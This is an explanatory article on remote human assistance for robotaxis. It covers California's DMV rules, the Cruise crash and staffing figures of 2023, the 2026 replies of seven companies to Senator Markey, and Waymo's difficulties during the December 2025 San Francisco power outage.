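# Remote assistance of robotaxis: California's DMV rules, the Cruise staffing figures and what "driverless" means

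## What remote assistance is, and what California required of it from 2018

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software in the vehicle, does the driving. Robotaxi companies also employ people in distant offices to answer the system's requests for help when it cannot handle a situation alone. Engineers call this work remote assistance. Any claim that the cars drive themselves depends partly on how often these people step in and what they do. California, the centre of American robotaxi testing, first regulated the work in 2018.

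### A request for help

Details differ between companies, but an ordinary request goes roughly like this. A robotaxi turns into a narrow street, comes up behind a delivery truck blocking its lane, and stops. Going round would mean crossing a double yellow line, and the software cannot determine with enough confidence whether the truck is parked or waiting in traffic. The vehicle sends a request over the mobile network to the company's remote centre. A worker there looks at the live camera pictures and answers that the truck is parked, or perhaps marks a path around it.

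The vehicle receives the answer as one more piece of information. The system checks it against current sensor data, and if a cyclist is coming up on the left, the vehicle waits until the way is clear. If the truck drives off before the answer arrives, the vehicle continues without it. Either way, the request counts as one assistance session.

Throughout, the ADS was performing the dynamic driving task. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rulebook of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines this task as every real-time function of driving in traffic, excluding the choice of destination: detecting objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, steering, signalling, speeding up and slowing down. In remote driving, a person at a console does some or all of that work. If the connection drops, a car receiving remote assistance waits, but a car being driven remotely loses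 its driver. Staffing also differs, since an assistant can serve several cars in turn and a remote driver can drive only one at a time.

The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear, because the DMV counts planning manoeuvres as part of the dynamic driving task, and a worker who marks a path round a truck has contributed to the plan. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, separates the two by who executes the manoeuvre. The standard's April 2021 edition introduced definitions of both terms, under which a remote assistant supplies information or advice and the automated driving system (ADS) still performs the whole dynamic driving task.

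Robotaxi companies classify their vehicles as Level 4. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, hours and speeds it was designed for. It also reaches a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without a human taking over. In practice, this is a stable stop. Level 5 has no limits on where or when the system can drive.

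A car can therefore ask for help and still be at Level 4, provided it could stop safely if nobody answered. The level doesn't depend on how often the car asks, so a vehicle that needs advice every few miles and one that needs it once a month can both qualify.

### The DMV and its permits

The DMV's authority comes from a 2012 statute, Senate Bill 1298, which directed it to write safety rules for autonomous vehicles on public roads. Its first rules, in 2014, allowed testing only with a person behind the wheel. Rules for driverless testing and for deployment took effect on 2 April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

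A testing permit lets a manufacturer run vehicles with its own staff or contractors to assess the technology. One version covers cars with a test driver and another covers cars without one. The public may ride in test vehicles, but only free of charge. A deployment permit covers use by the public, including rides for a fare. A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may run a commercial passenger service.

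To test without a driver, a manufacturer itself had to certify that its vehicles could operate with no driver inside and that they met the SAE description of Level 4 or Level 5. The DMV had considered a demonstration test before an independent examiner. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that the department dropped the idea because it could not write pass-or-fail criteria that all examiners would use.

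In the first sixteen months, the California DMV received three applications for driverless testing, issued one permit and received no applications to deploy, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its later rules on delivery vehicles.

### One term for two jobs

The 2018 definitions include only one remote role, the remote operator, with no separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving. Section 227.02 describes the remote operator as a person who holds the proper class of licence for the type of vehicle, does not sit in the driver's seat, "engages and monitors" the vehicle, and can talk to its occupants over a communication link. The operator "may also have the ability to perform the dynamic driving task" or to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This description covers both workers who only answer questions and workers who steer from a console, and California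 did not separate the two until April 2026.

The part of the definition about driving was added late in the drafting. In March 2017 the DMV proposed a definition that covered someone who engages or monitors the technology from outside the vehicle. It widened the wording that October. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) explains that the department wanted to let operators ride in a seat other than the driver's and to permit actual remote driving when a situation called for it.

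One commenter wanted the DMV to require some form of human intervention, at least in the early phase of deployment, and pointed out that a remote operator did not have to be able to take control. Uber wanted confirmation that the remote operator's job did not require driving the car or triggering a safe stop. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the California DMV answered both by pointing to the words "may also have the ability", which made remote driving optional. Some press coverage at the time made the rule sound stricter. Baron (2018), in *The Mercury News*, relayed a summary by the news site Recode in which the remote operator had to be "ready to take over as needed".

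The DMV also had to decide how closely anyone should watch a driverless test car. Its October draft defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that needs a human test driver to supervise it continuously, which did not fit a car without one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, suggested that the manufacturer should "remotely monitor" the performance of such cars. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, suggested adding "or remote operator", and the DMV did. Volkswagen asked the DMV to replace "supervise" with "monitor", but the DMV kept "supervise", noting that supervision includes responding as needed.

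Read literally, the definition made a driverless test car one that "requires a human test driver or a remote operator to continuously supervise" its driving, even though its maker had certified it at Level 4 or above. Uber objected that a remote operator's responsibilities might differ from the continuous supervision of a driver behind the wheel. The California DMV answered that the sentence only defined a term and that the operator's duties were in section 227.38. The duties in that section are considerably lighter than continuous supervision.

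### Duties in testing and after deployment

Section 227.38 required a communication link between the vehicle and the remote operator. The link had to carry information on the vehicle's location and status, and let the operator and passengers talk if a failure endangered anyone or kept the vehicle from working as intended. The manufacturer had to certify that it would continuously monitor "the status of the vehicle and the two-way communication link", and explain how. Monitoring a vehicle's status is a lesser task than supervising its driving, and a screen showing which cars are online and working properly could arguably meet the monitoring requirement.

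The section set no standard for video, delay or reliability. When commenters asked what would count as a valid link, the California DMV replied that it had not specified a technology so that manufacturers could decide what suited their vehicles. It said the link was for emergencies, especially when a car is failing with a passenger inside and no driver to help. Its explanation did not mention routine questions, such as one about a parked truck.

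Remote operators had to complete a training programme covering the technology under test, emergencies and hazardous driving scenarios. The manufacturer gave the DMV a course outline and the date each operator finished. An earlier draft of the rules would have required the full test-driver course, but the DMV dropped this because it thought remote operators did not need training meant for someone at conventional controls. Besides their own training, remote operators needed only the right class of licence. They did not have to meet the conditions on test drivers' records, which were three years with a licence, no more than one point for violations, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction.

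The manufacturer also had to write a law enforcement interaction plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. The plan had to explain how to tell whether the car was in autonomous mode, how to switch that mode off if possible, how to move the car off the road and how to reach a remote operator "who is available at all times that the vehicle is in operation". The California DMV said officers dealing with a traffic violation or a crash needed this round-the-clock availability.

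Section 228.06 applied weaker versions of some of the testing rules to deployed vehicles. It required a link between the vehicle and "the remote operator, if any". San Francisco's transport agencies asked the DMV to delete "if any" so that passengers could always reach a person. The department did not address the merits of the request, because state law required it to respond only to comments on text it had just changed. Unlike the testing rules, the section did not require continuous monitoring or operator training. It did require a police interaction plan like the one for testing, which presupposes a remote operator on call at all times and so seems inconsistent with "if any".

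A deployment application also had to describe how a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle would come to a complete stop if its technology failed in a way that endangered people. The deployment rules define an autonomous vehicle as one capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". On paper, a car that needed continuous supervision during testing no longer needed it once its maker had a deployment permit.

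### What the rules left out

The sections on definitions, testing, reporting and deployment applications set no ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The basic fee for testing with drivers covered up to 10 vehicles and up to 20 named test drivers, while the driverless fee covered up to 10 vehicles and did not mention operators. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) told clients to expect efficiencies from having one remote operator test multiple vehicles. The DMV could have used the training dates to count how many operators a company had trained, but not how many were on shift or how many cars each one watched.

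Companies did not have to report how often their vehicles asked for help, how long the sessions lasted or what the operators answered. The closest proposal in the California DMV's record came from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, which suggested a report on every failure, with details of any communication link between the vehicle and the remote operator. The department again declined to respond, on the same procedural ground.

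Companies reported disengagements once a year, and only for test vehicles. Section 227.50 defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires it. A remote assistance session did not count as a disengagement because it leaves autonomous mode on.

Commenters wanted disengagement reports to leave out cases in which a test driver takes the wheel because the system cannot handle roadworks. The California DMV refused, because the reports were meant to identify situations in which the technology could not operate safely. But if the same car met the same roadworks without a driver, and a remote worker told it which lane was open, there was no disengagement to report. A company could therefore report fewer disengagements by using remote workers instead of test drivers to help its cars, without improving the software.

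Remote driving is harder to classify under the rules. Companies had to state in their annual reports who initiated each disengagement, and "remote operator" was one of the choices, so the DMV evidently expected remote operators to switch the system off at times. A remote takeover for safety or after a failure would have counted as a disengagement, but one made only to get a stuck car moving might not have. During a takeover, the car was in no mode that the rules recognised, because in autonomous mode the technology performs the driving task, and "conventional mode" meant a person in the driver's seat.

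California did not require disengagement reports for deployed vehicles. The California DMV had defended the reports as a view of the technology "while it is in a developmental stage", which may explain why it required them only for testing. A large amount of driving came to fall outside the reports. The California Assembly Transportation Committee put all companies' test miles at just over 9 million for the year to November 2025. Waymo, which the committee named as the only company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. The same exemption had covered the deployed cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, until the DMV suspended its permits in October 2023.

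## The Cruise figures of November 2023 and Kyle Vogt's reply

Cruise lost its driverless permits over a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and over what it later told the DMV about it. At 9.29 that evening a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next nine seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using the reports of Cruise's outside investigators. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 20 feet before its wheels slipped and the software stopped it, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

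Cruise's remote assistants worked in Scottsdale, Arizona. According to Fortune (2024), they were hourly staff who monitored the fleet day and night from cubicles with three screens each. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car had started moving without their advice, and Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval.

It is less clear what the assistants understood at the time. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). A Cruise employee had interviewed members of the remote team on 10 and 12 October. According to the employee's notes, one member saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's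 mass layoffs on 14 December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

The notes therefore indicate that the remote team could see the impact and the pullover, but they don't establish whether anyone there realised the woman was still under the car. Koopman goes further and writes that the team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. He also points out that the remote staff were contractors, so the report's statement about which "Cruise employee" first opened the remote centre's data does not cover them.

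The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October. It accused Cruise of showing it only part of the video and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Quinn Emanuel later concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, probably over a faulty connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

### What the New York Times reported

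On 3 November the New York Times published a story by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz and Yiwen Lu about Cruise's troubles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noticed two figures in it. As Brooks (2024) quotes the passage, half of Cruise's 400 cars had been in San Francisco, supported by "a vast operations staff, with 1.5 workers per vehicle". These workers "intervened to assist the company's vehicles every 2.5 to five miles".

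The newspaper attributed the mileage to two unnamed people familiar with Cruise's operations. The staffing figure covered operations staff, and the passage did not include the number of remote assistants among them. It is also unclear whether the ratio of 1.5 workers per vehicle applied to the 200 cars in San Francisco, for a total of 300 workers, or to all 400 cars, for a total of 600.

According to the same passage, workers often had to do something "to remotely control a car" after it signalled a problem. This phrase could mean remote driving, remote assistance or both, and California's term "remote operator" is ambiguous in the same way.

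### What Cruise confirmed and disputed

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied in a comment on the forum Hacker News. Brooks reproduces the comment and dates it to 4 November. Vogt wrote that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average "in complex urban environments". He said that the newspaper's mileage figure measured how often the cars opened an assistance session, that they often did so before they were certain of needing help, and that many sessions ended before a person looked. Many sessions were requests to confirm that the car could proceed, which took seconds. Others took longer and involved "guiding the AV through tricky situations".

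Vogt wrote that Cruise deliberately kept more assistants than its small fleet needed, so that it could handle local bursts of requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car. He also believed the figure of 1.5 included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the vehicles.

Cruise then gave CNBC further figures, which Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* repeats. Typically, a remote assistance session occurred every four to five miles, and there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Tiffany Testo, a Cruise spokesperson, said a car might request help when roadworks blocked its intended path or when the software could not identify an object. She said the assistant was "providing wayfinding intel to the AV, not controlling it remotely". Assistants trained for two weeks before they started.

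Vogt and Testo confirmed that remote help was routine and that the newspaper's mileage was roughly right for how often cars requested it. They disputed that every request was an intervention and that the assistants controlled the cars. Vogt was less definite about the staffing figure. He said only what he believed it included, although as chief executive he could presumably have found out how many people did each job. He did not explain in his comment why the newspaper's range started at 2.5 miles and Cruise's at four.

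The most important omission is how often a person's answer changed what the car did. Vogt wrote that "many" sessions ended before anyone looked, which could mean a third of them or nine-tenths. With a session every 4.5 miles, a person would have changed the car's plan every 45 miles if one session in ten led to a change, or about every 11 miles if four in ten did. These shares are hypothetical, but both are compatible with everything Vogt wrote. Even a simple "yes" can matter, because without it the car might have stayed where it was.

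### Working the numbers

Cruise's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the sessions lasted. If the cars averaged 12 mph in city traffic, including stops, and opened a session every 4.5 miles, the middle of Cruise's range, then a session began about every 22 minutes. Sessions that took up 2–4% of that time would have lasted 27 to 54 seconds. At an average of 15 mph, they would have lasted 22 to 43 seconds.

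These averages include the sessions that nobody looked at. If half of all sessions closed on their own after five seconds, the other half would have averaged roughly 50 to 100 seconds. So besides the quick confirmations Vogt described, a good number of sessions probably took a minute or more.

Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. One seat for every 15 to 20 cars therefore requires 0.21 to 0.28 assistants per car, which is 14–19% of a workforce of 1.5 people per car. A fleet of 400 cars would have 84 to 112 assistants among 600 workers.

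This estimate assumes that the New York Times counted everyone employed and that Cruise's ratio referred to assistants on duty. Allowing for holidays and sick leave would raise the share somewhat. If the newspaper had counted only people on shift, the share would drop to 3–4%. Either way, most of the 1.5 workers per vehicle did work other than remote assistance, as Vogt believed. Koopman mentions, for example, the field crews who recovered disabled cars in San Francisco. But the calculation relies on Cruise's own ratio, so it can only show whether the company's account is consistent with the newspaper's.

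Vogt's claim of overstaffing is harder to assess. An assistant covering 15 cars that are each in session 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars at 4%, the assistant is busy for 80% of the shift, which leaves little room for a burst of requests.

Statistics support his expectation about larger fleets, up to a point. Suppose each car is in session 3% of the time and cars ask for help independently of one another. A fleet of 200 has six sessions open at once on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Allowing three standard deviations for busy moments, it needs about 13 assistants, or one per 15 cars, which happens to match the better-staffed end of Cruise's ratio. A fleet of 2,000 has 60 sessions open on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6, and needs about 83 assistants, or one per 24 cars.

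A larger fleet therefore needs fewer assistants per car, because peaks in demand are smaller relative to the average. But even a huge fleet would still need at least one assistant per 33 cars unless the cars spent less time in remote assistance sessions. The saving would also be smaller in practice, because a street closure can leave several cars needing help at once.

### Whether the cars were autonomous

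Before the New York Times story appeared, Brooks had written that there was "no remote human in the driving loop" on any of his almost forty rides in Cruise cars. If those rides averaged three miles, Cruise's figures imply that the cars opened about 26 sessions during them.

He felt that Cruise had fooled him. In his view, "driverless" means that no human takes part in the actual driving, so a service does not qualify if it depends on people to get its cars through difficult situations, even for a small share of the time. He added that the cars performed badly even with this help, and that he regularly saw them block traffic for 30 minutes. Vogt's averages give little information about such cases. One 30-minute stop lasts as long as 33 to 67 sessions of the average length estimated above.

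Vogt's reply only partly answers this argument. If Testo's description was accurate, the assistants supplied information, the ADS performed the driving task, and the service was compatible with Level 4. Brooks applied a stricter standard, though probably one closer to what passengers understood by "driverless". Vogt's phrase about guiding cars through tricky situations also doesn't specify how much of the plan came from the assistant. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman writes that the news should not have been a scandal, because other companies also use remote staff and have good reason to. Yet he considers these people drivers "in a practical sense", whatever the companies call them.

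Cruise had not concealed that the remote staff existed. In September 2022 The Drive reported that Vogt, when asked whether he could foresee removing remote human oversight, had replied "Why?" The November 2023 figures revealed how often the cars requested help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that he had known about remote operators but had no idea they were involved so frequently.

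Marcus compared Cruise to Theranos, the company that sold blood tests its technology could not deliver. His comparison depended on what the figures meant, and he allowed that Cruise might simply be "super fussy and super careful" about minor matters. Before judging, he wanted to know what the operators were doing and how the cars would manage without them. A few hours later he added that Vogt had essentially confirmed that the cars needed very regular human intervention. But Vogt had confirmed that they regularly requested help, and there were still only general answers to Marcus's questions about what the operators did.

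The number of requests for help is a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on how readily the software requests it. Cautious software will open many sessions it turns out not to need, while software that fails to recognise trouble will open few. On 2 October the car moved without the human judgement it needed first. Koopman sees this as a central difficulty for immature systems. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he rejects the industry's position that assistants have no role in safety because they only give hints.

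### Whether the business could pay

Brooks's second argument was that companies wanted driverless taxis to avoid paying drivers, but Cruise was paying people to help its cars. Marcus thought no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators "anything like that often". He also took the staffing figure to mean 1.5 "external operators" per vehicle, which the New York Times had not reported.

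The cost of remote assistance depends on how many cars one person can serve, which depends only partly on how often the cars request help. A taxi driven around the clock needs 4.2 drivers. At Cruise's ratio, a robotaxi in service for the same hours needs 0.21 to 0.28 assistants, or 5–7% as much labour. Brad Templeton, in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, likewise concluded that the requests did not hurt commercial viability. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, fewer per vehicle than Cruise (Waymo, 2026).

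The critics have a stronger case if they count the whole operations staff. A taxi on the road for 80 hours a week needs only two drivers, who often do the cleaning and refuelling as well. Replacing two drivers with 1.5 operations workers saves little, and the operator still has to pay for sensors, computers and engineers. Vogt replied that cleaning, charging and maintenance would also become more efficient as the fleet grew, but Cruise closed before it could test that forecast.

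Remote assistance was a small part of GM's spending on Cruise. If each assistant cost $60,000 a year, 84 to 112 assistants would have cost $5–7 million a year. According to Brooks, GM put $1.9 billion into Cruise in 2023.

### The rest of the industry

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Marcus that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". In *Missy Cummings*, an early 2025 podcast episode from the Center for Auto Safety, she argued that the cars were far from autonomous because remote teams interpreted signs for them and helped them decide what to do. She also said that nobody regulated this work, and that the woman in the San Francisco crash had nearly died because the remote centre had no emergency stop button.

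Vogt had spoken only for Cruise, so his reply could not show what other companies did. Later evidence supports Cummings on secrecy. Senator Markey's office found in 2026 that every company it asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervened. Her statement about regulation is too broad for California, whose 2018 rules set some duties for remote operators in driverless tests, though they did not require a remote stop control.

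A stop button would probably have helped only a little on 2 October. The assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, and the car stopped less than nine seconds after the impact, so they would have had only a few seconds to understand a slightly delayed video and react. Koopman's proposal that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision would have prevented the dragging, provided that the staff recognised where the woman was before letting the car move.

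Brooks extended his criticism to other companies. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises his view that Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all relied on remote operators who monitored the cars and intervened when needed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) named the human intervention rate as the key metric for the future of self-driving cars in the United States, whereas Vogt's reply had given the rate of requests for assistance.

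### The end of Cruise

Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023, about two weeks after his comment. Fortune (2023) noted that his farewell posts did not mention the crash. On 29 November GM's chief financial officer said spending on Cruise would fall by hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, and in mid-December Cruise laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the business.

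## What seven companies told a US senator in 2026

Cruise closed without revealing how often a person's answer changed what its cars did. Other companies had published little about this either. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked them for the figures.

### Markey's questions

On 3 February Markey wrote to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and the self-driving truck company Aurora. In the letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), he accepted that remote assistants guide the cars and do not steer or brake them. But he thought that in practice it could be hard to tell operating a car from giving its software specific directives. He worried that a slow connection could leave an assistant looking at outdated pictures, that hostile actors could seize an overseas assistance centre, and that no federal rule required assistants to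 be sober.

Markey also doubted the figures companies had already published. An anonymous former remote operator at Waymo told Reuters in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the system about 30 times a day, yet Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. California did not count remote assistance sessions as disengagements, which may explain part of the gap.

The senator asked 14 questions. The one most directly relevant to autonomy was how many assistance sessions took place per mile or per trip, and in what share of them human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. He also asked about staff locations, delays, crashes in which remote assistance played a part, and the ratio of assistants to vehicles.

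The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines, but he could not give the numbers. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Markey's reply that "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue". Within two weeks the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) had asked the transportation secretary to investigate foreign-based assistants too.

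### Waymo's answers

Markey's office published the seven replies as one file, which begins with Aurora's (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote on 17 February that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles that drove more than 4 million miles a week. About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff included the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing.

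Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants take one request, usually for a few seconds, then return to a common pool instead of watching a particular car. Some requests only concern whether a car is clean or occupied, while others require an assistant to suggest a path round an obstacle.

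Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its Philippine ones. A car at 25 mph covers about 5.5 feet in the shorter time and 9 feet in the longer. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter to someone steering the car, but much less to someone answering a question, because the whole exchange takes seconds. Markey's office cited research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo gave no worst-case figure, although Markey had asked for one.

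Waymo wrote that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests on their own before an assistant answers. Vogt had claimed this only for "many" of Cruise's sessions. Waymo also said software improvements had materially reduced the number of requests per mile. It gave no number for either claim, and argued that the count of requests was not material to understanding the system's performance. This is a reasonable objection to counting requests. But Waymo also withheld the figure for the second half of Markey's question, how often human input altered the plan, and the objection does not apply to that.

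The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A member of the Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Waymo also designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. A Cruise car pulled over after a collision in October 2023 with a woman underneath it, and Koopman proposed that cars should wait instead. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in early 2026, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

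### Tesla and the other companies

In its reply of 26 March, Tesla wrote that its remote staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the reply, however, Tesla wrote that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary. Without taking direct control, staff can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. Tesla said it allows direct control so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a field worker.

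Seven weeks earlier, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, had told the Senate hearing that the "go, stop, steer" controls were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", as Tangermann quotes him. Moravy was talking about protection against hackers, but his statement is hard to reconcile with Tesla's letter. Tesla also gave no figure for delay, which matters more to remote driving than to remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels 4.4 feet in 300 milliseconds.

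Only Motional gave figures on how remote assistance work had changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, a drop Motional attributed to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

However, Motional did not publish the total number of sessions, so its figures show only that the mix of problems changed, not whether the cars needed help less often. Suppose its cars had 100 sessions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the obstacle sessions fell to fewer than one and the other ten stayed constant, obstacles would make up 6% of the total, and the cars would need help about 89% less often. But obstacles would also make up 6% if there were still 100 sessions and six were about obstacles, in which case the cars would need help as often as before.

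Zoox, Nuro, May Mobility and Aurora wrote that their staff cannot drive the vehicles and that the ADS decides whether to follow their advice. Zoox added that it tracks how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if the assistants have too much to do.

### What the companies withheld

No company disclosed how often its vehicles requested help or how often the answers changed the vehicles' plans. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. Tesla skipped the question and referred to trade secrets in general terms.

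Waymo claimed confidentiality for three of the 14 questions. Those three covered the rate and effect of remote assistance sessions, incidents to which assistance had contributed, and internal policies, including operator-to-vehicle ratios. Waymo argued that the session data would show competitors its engineering progress. The session rate probably would reveal something about that progress, which is also why Markey wanted it. Motional was the only company to say explicitly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss.

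Markey's office published his conclusions on 31 March in the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. He wrote that the use of remote staff raised "serious questions" about how autonomous the cars were, and that the companies were hiding key information about this. He also found that Waymo used overseas staff and that they lacked US driving licences. He criticised the wide range of average delays, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and doubted the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

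In a statement the same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate. He was also preparing a bill covering assistants' location and qualifications, delays, and reporting.

### Working out Waymo's ratio

Waymo withheld its ratio of vehicles to assistants, but the figures in its letter, 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants, work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. In practice, each assistant serves fewer, because some vehicles are always parked, charging or under repair.

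Mileage is a better basis. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Four million miles divided by those hours is about 340 miles per assistant-hour. That works out to roughly 28 moving cars per assistant at an average speed of 12 mph, 23 at 15 mph and 17 at 20 mph. Time spent on fast roads raises the average speed. Cruise's stated ratio was 15–20 cars per assistant, but the two companies may have counted different jobs, since Waymo's 70 include people who check for litter and people who handle crashes.

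These figures also imply that Waymo's cars get help for at most about 3.5% of their driving time, since there are 28 moving cars per assistant and each assistant helps one car at a time. That still allows frequent help. An assistant who spent half of each hour on 30-second sessions would give 60 answers in the time the cars drove 340 miles, or one every 5.7 miles. Waymo's real rate may be far lower, but its staffing level doesn't prove that its cars depend on people less than Cruise's did.

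### Four tests of autonomy

Markey and the companies disagreed partly because they applied different tests. The companies relied mainly on who performs the driving task and what happens when the link fails, which are close to the criteria for Level 4. Markey relied mainly on how often human input changes the plan. Brooks and Marcus had also used that test against Cruise, along with the number of staff each car needs, which determines whether the business saves labour.

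If a car's software did all the steering and could always stop safely, but a person had to choose its path at every other junction, the car would pass the companies' tests and fail Markey's. A car that needed a remote driver for one minute a year would briefly fail the first test but do very well on the third and fourth.

The replies cover the four tests unevenly:

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | If the link fails | How often human input changes the plan | Staff per vehicle |
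|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Car drives on to a suitable place and pulls over | No figure | About 70 on duty for 3,000+ vehicles |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | No answer | No figure | No figure |
| Motional | No | Car moves to or stays in a safe position and stops | No figure | No figure |
| Zoox | No | Car can pull over by itself | No figure | No figure |
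| Nuro | No | Car comes to a safe state | No figure | No figure |
| May Mobility | No | No answer | No figure | No figure |
| Aurora | No | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | No figure | No figure |

The companies said their cars stop if they lose the connection to a remote assistant. Markey's office argued that this shows the cars depend on the assistant. They do need the assistant to complete the trip, but the companies were claiming only that the cars would remain safe. Whether a stop is safe also depends on where the car stops and who is behind it.

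### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed the answers.

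Waymo gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission in January. According to Waymo (2026), requests were well above normal from about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion.

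After over 96% of the stops, the car continued "driving fully autonomously". People had to retrieve the car after the others, of which there were at most 64. But the commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, including from a remote assistant. The 96% therefore presumably includes many cars that moved off only after a person had answered.

The number of dark signals alone does not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could finish in under an hour. Waymo may have had fewer people on duty in December, and they were serving other cities too. Even so, the requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than usual, or required assistants with a particular certification, since Waymo sends each type of request only to staff it has certified for it.

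San Francisco's account of the outage describes more serious problems than Waymo's. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Firefighters arriving at the substation at 2.20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of the way, although Waymo described the first hours of the outage as free of notable problems.

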